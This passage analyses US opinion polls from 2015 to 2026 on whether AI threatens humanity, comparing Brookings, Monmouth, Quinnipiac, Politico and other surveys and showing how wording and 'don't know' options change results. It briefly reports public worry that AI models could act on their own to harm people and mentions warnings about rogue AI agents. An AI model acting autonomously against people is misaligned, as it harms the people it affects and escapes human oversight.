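Thirty-four percent of Brookings's respondents expected AI to make their day-to-day life easier, 13 percent expected it to make life harder, and 53 percent had no answer. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 55 percent expected more harm than good. Among those who gave an opinion, the favorable share was 72 percent in 2018 and 38 percent in 2026. Part of this fall must come from the different wording, because a tool can make life easier and still do harm, for example to a student who lets it write every essay. But on Quinnipiac's own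 question, the share expecting more harm also rose, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

Forty-two percent of respondents thought government officials should regulate AI, 17 percent thought they should not, and 41 percent had no answer. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, found that nearly two thirds of voters supported government regulation of AI. Among respondents with an opinion in 2018, 71 percent already supported regulation, so overall support may have grown from 42 percent mainly because more people now have an opinion.

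### Men, women and "don't know"

Brookings reported the percentages of men and women who gave one particular answer to seven of its ten questions. Men were more likely than women to give that answer in all seven cases, whether or not it was favorable to AI. They were more likely to expect fewer jobs (42 percent against 34), less privacy (54 against 44) and an easier daily life (41 against 28), and more likely to want regulation (48 against 37).

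This pattern would be expected if more women than men chose "don't know", which may also explain the gap on the threat question. When Pew asked in 2026 whether China or the United States was ahead, 37 percent of women were not sure, compared with 29 percent of men.

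## How later US polls on AI as a threat compare

Pollsters have since asked Americans whether they worry about AI ending the human race, how large the risk is, and whether they expect it to happen. Two polls taken less than four months apart in 2026 found 27 and 73 percent. A later figure can therefore differ from the 32 percent of 2018 simply because the pollster asked a different question.

### Other polls from 2018 and 2019

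The closest poll in time is the one that Zhang and Dafoe ran through YouGov's online panel from June 6 to 14, 2018, four weeks after the Brookings survey. They described "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They then asked what its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run:

- extremely good: 5 percent
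- on balance good: 21 percent
- more or less neutral: 21 percent
- on balance bad: 22 percent
- extremely bad, possibly human extinction: 12 percent
- don't know: 18 percent

In total, 34 percent expected a bad outcome, close to the 32 percent who told Brookings that AI is a threat. Brookings offered no neutral answer, so a fairer comparison leaves out both the neutral and the undecided. On that basis, 56 percent (34 / (34 + 27)) expected a bad outcome, compared with 57 percent in the Brookings survey who saw AI as a threat. The match is closer than one would expect, because Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines far more capable than any that existed, while Brookings asked about AI in general.

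In mid-2018, 12 percent of Americans chose Zhang and Dafoe's most extreme answer. Unlike "threat" in the Brookings survey, that answer partly separates fear of extinction from other fears. It does so only partly because the word "possibly" means it also covers outcomes short of extinction.

Both surveys were online, but the don't-know share was 44 percent in the Brookings survey and 18 percent in Zhang and Dafoe's, so the online format alone doesn't explain Brookings's high figure. At the start of their survey, Zhang and Dafoe also asked 573 people how likely AI was to cause widespread harm within ten years, and only about 10 percent didn't know. The average estimate was a 45 percent chance, which tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of 15 global risks. The estimates for natural disasters and cyber attacks were 69 and 68 percent.

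The pollster Scott Rasmussen used wording closer to Brookings's. In April 2019, according to the television station KREM, 57 percent of 1,004 registered voters called AI a threat to the human race and 43 percent did not. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) quotes the fuller wording, "at least somewhat of a threat". A blog's copy of the release, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019), says the figure had risen three points from about 54 percent in November, six months after the Brookings survey. A three-point rise between samples of this size could easily be chance.

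Only 10 percent of voters in the Rasmussen poll thought AI was no threat at all. The other 33 percent who didn't see a threat must have chosen a milder answer. Brookings didn't offer one, so people with that view had to pick "threat", "no threat" or "don't know".

### The same question before and after ChatGPT

Few pollsters have asked about AI as a threat in the same words before and after ChatGPT's release. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, found no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI.

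The best repeated question on human survival comes from the Monmouth University Poll (2023). Its interviewers telephoned random samples of adults in spring 2015 and in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and asked how worried they were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
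| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Don't know (volunteered) | 1% | 0% |

The worried share rose from 44 to 55 percent. Allowing for the weighting in both polls, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points, so the 11-point rise is probably real. Almost nobody was undecided in either year, so the rise also can't come from undecided people making up their minds.

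In a 2015 poll, 30 percent of respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", yet 99 percent said how worried they were about human extinction. The interviewers had given them a definition and did not offer "don't know" as an option, so some of those answers can't have meant much.

Americans became more worried about survival between the two Monmouth polls, but their other opinions about AI hardly changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 42 to 41 percent, and the share expecting it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 percent. Some of the rise in worry about survival may have come before the Brookings survey, which falls between the two polls, because Monmouth has no figure for 2018.

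YouGov began a similar series in April 2023, asking how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the 20,810 adults who answered YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, by September 2026 concern had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. Overall concern also rose, unless moderates became much less concerned. The series began after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't measure how concerned people were in 2018.

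Two other repeated questions are about AI's risks more broadly. Research!America (2026), a group that promotes medical research, has polled with Zogby Analytics since 2020. Respondents choose between two statements, one that AI has "tremendous potential" to improve their lives and one that it poses "significant risks" to their quality of life, such as job loss or abuse of data. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026. Among those who chose either statement, it rose from about 39 to 53 percent.

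The other is Pew Research Center's question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Dreksler and colleagues report that the "more concerned" share rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the share was again 52 percent in June 2026, so on this measure the whole rise came within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

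### Polls from 2023 to 2026

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 began exactly five years after the Brookings survey. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports that 61 percent of 4,415 adults believed AI poses risks to humanity, 22 percent did not, and 17 percent were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 73 percent saw risks, compared with 57 percent who saw a threat in 2018. But many people would accept that a technology poses risks without calling it a threat.

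In 2025, Gallup asked respondents to choose whether AI was just the latest in a long line of useful technologies or something very different that "threatens to harm humans and society". Gallup's *AI* reports that 49 percent chose each answer. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71 percent saw AI as another useful technology, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it.

One of the two polls that asked for predictions was a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, conducted online for Yahoo in October 2025. Most respondents thought AI would destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central (2025), yet 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have given both answers. The two beliefs are compatible, but some people were probably using "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

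The magazine The Argument got a much lower figure in its poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked other issues higher, so either they think it is far off or they don't hold the belief firmly.

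In one of several September 2026 polls, conducted for Politico, Public First asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen percent answered "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent "moderate" (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026), which leaves about 15 percent without an answer.

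At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University published the highest figure, 73 percent. In its poll, 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Some pollsters also asked where the harm would come from. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

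The table puts the main results side by side. The last column removes people without an opinion.

| Poll | Method and sample | Question | Sees a threat | No opinion | Among opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, spring 2015 | Telephone, 1,005 adults | Worried about a threat to the human race's existence | 44% | 1% | 44% |
| Brookings, May 2018 | Google Surveys, 1,535 internet users | Threat or no threat to human beings | 32% | 44% | 57% |
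| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Online panel, 2,000 adults | Highly capable AI bad for humanity | 34% | 18% | 42% |
| Scott Rasmussen, April 2019 | 1,004 registered voters | At least somewhat of a threat to the human race | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Telephone, 805 adults | Same as in 2015 | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Online, 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 13% | 53% |
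| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Online, 4,415 adults | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% | 17% | 73% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Gallup Panel, US adults | AI threatens harm, or is just the latest technology | 49% | 2% | 50% |
| The Argument, June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | none reported | – |
| Public First, September 2026 | Online, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 15% | 74% |
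| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Telephone, US adults | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% | 2% | 74% |

(For Gallup, Public First and Quinnipiac, the no-opinion figure is what remains after the other answers. For YouGov, it is the last of the five answers, apparently "don't know".)

### How the answer options change the result

Someone could choose figures from this table to show either a rising or a falling trend. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who saw a threat fell by 7 points in the seven years between the Brookings and Gallup polls, but rose by 16 points in the five years between the Brookings and Reuters/Ipsos polls.

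Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026 to see how much wording matters. The surveys asked whether people view AI positively or negatively, but answer options affect responses to questions about threats in the same way. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac's March poll had no middle answer, and 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good.

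The negative shares in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys are only 3 points apart, but the positive shares are 25 points apart. Among people who took a side, 85 percent were negative in Pew's survey and 62 percent in Quinnipiac's. A middle answer seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise have been mildly positive, although the wording may also have contributed to the gap, since "excited" is stronger than "good". Brookings offered no middle answer on the threat question, so some people with mixed views may be among the 44 percent.

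People are also more likely to give an opinion on a scale than to choose between two sides. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 2 percent of respondents had no opinion when asked how concerned they were about human survival, but 13 percent had none when asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. The Brookings questions on worry and on the threat show the same pattern, with a larger gap.

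A disadvantage of scales is that someone has to decide which answers count as "yes". In the Politico poll, the share seeing a danger is 17, 37 or 63 percent, depending on whether the count starts at "almost certain", "significant" or "moderate". Quinnipiac's total would fall from 73 to 38 percent without the "somewhat concerned". Quinnipiac's wording also made concern easy to express, because it
asked about "future" systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. A person who puts the chance of that at 5 percent can reasonably be concerned and still not say that AI "represents a threat".

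Roser included only probability samples and warned against online panels that anyone can join. In one such panel he cited, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent in a random sample by Pew. The Politico poll was online and Quinnipiac's was by telephone, yet both found that 74 percent of people with an opinion saw some danger. The questions were worded too differently for the match to prove much, but the high figures of September 2026 don't come only from online polls.

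### How much of the rise since 2018 is real

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is 41 points higher than Brookings's 32 percent. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the gap is 17 points (74 percent against 57), so more than half of the 41-point gap comes from the difference in how many people answered "don't know".

Some of that fall in "don't know" answers is also real. In Monmouth's polls, the share of Americans who had heard of AI rose from 70 to 91 percent between 2015 and 2023, and the share who had heard a lot about recent developments nearly tripled, to 35 percent. People who had no view in 2018 and see a threat now have not changed sides, but they still add to the number who see a threat. The effect is probably modest, though. On the Research!America question, which kept the same options throughout, the "not sure" share fell from about 16 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2026. That 7-point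 fall is much smaller than the drop from 44 percent in the Brookings survey to 2 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, so most of the larger drop must come from how the pollsters asked.

The remaining 17 points could reflect a change of opinion or a difference in wording. The older polls suggest that a question about concern gives a lower figure than one about a threat, which would make the real rise larger. Monmouth's question about worry got 44 percent in 2015, well below the 57 percent of opinion-holders who told Brookings three years later that AI was a threat. The threat question may have picked up people who feared for jobs or privacy but not for human survival.

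A better comparison for Quinnipiac's poll is therefore with Monmouth's. Both pollsters telephoned random samples, gave people four degrees of worry or concern, and asked about human survival:

- 2015 (Monmouth): 44 percent worried, including 16 percent very worried
- 2023 (Monmouth): 55 percent worried, including 25 percent very worried
- 2026 (Quinnipiac): 73 percent concerned, including 38 percent very concerned.

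If the level in 2018 was between the first two figures, the increase since then would be 18 to 29 points. The real increase is probably smaller, because "concerned" is a milder word than "worried". But the share giving the strongest answer has more than doubled since 2015, and the small difference in wording is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

The September 2026 polls also followed a burst of alarming news. Landymore recounts that an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac itself mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Some of the concern may fade once these stories are out of the news.

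Brookings's figure may be a little too low because of its sample. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, only 28 percent of college graduates were worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with about half of everyone else. When Sostek tested Google Surveys, its samples overrepresented graduates by 11 to 17 points. If the Brookings sample did the same, and education had a similar effect on answers to its threat question, the share of people with an opinion who saw a threat would be 2 to 4 points too low.

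Polling by party suggests that some Americans did change their minds, at least after 2023. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70 percent of people who had voted for Donald Trump believed AI threatens humanity, compared with 60 percent of Joe Biden's voters, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Within each poll, both sides answered the same question, so a difference in wording can't easily explain the reversal. The reversal also fits the rise among liberals in YouGov's series.

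If everyone in the Brookings survey had been forced to choose, between 32 and 76 percent could have called AI a threat. Polls from around 2018 help narrow that range. Almost everyone gave an answer in Monmouth's 2015 poll and Rasmussen's November 2018 poll, where the totals were 44 and 54 percent. If the Brookings total had fallen between those figures, 27 to 50 percent of its undecided respondents would have called AI a threat, compared with 57 percent of those who gave an opinion. This is only a rough guess, because neither pollster used Brookings's wording.

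### Men and women, young and old

In the Brookings survey, 35 percent of men and 28 percent of women called AI a threat. Other polls do not show more concern among men. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 45 percent of women and 42 percent of men were worried that AI could threaten human existence, and 20 percent of women were very worried, compared with 12 percent of men. Gallup found little difference between the sexes in 2025.

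Zhang and Dafoe found that 39 percent of men and 25 percent of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence. They considered this noteworthy because some writers had argued that mainly men fear advanced AI. They did not publish a similar comparison for their question on good and bad outcomes.

The men's lead in 2018 may therefore come from women choosing "don't know" more often, although the difference between women and men would have to be about 12 points to explain the whole gap. That is plausible, because only 63 percent of women in Monmouth's 2015 poll had heard of artificial intelligence, compared with 76 percent of men.

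Google's guesses about gender make this explanation harder to accept in full. If they were as unreliable in 2018 as in Pew's test, a 12-point gap between the inferred groups would mean a gap of about 24 points between actual men and women, almost twice the gap in familiarity. "Don't know" answers probably explain part of the men's lead, and chance or the make-up of the sample may explain the rest.

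Brookings found that people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to see AI as a threat. But in Monmouth's 2023 poll, worry that AI could threaten human existence increased with age, from 46 percent of people under 35 to 61 percent of those aged 55 and over.
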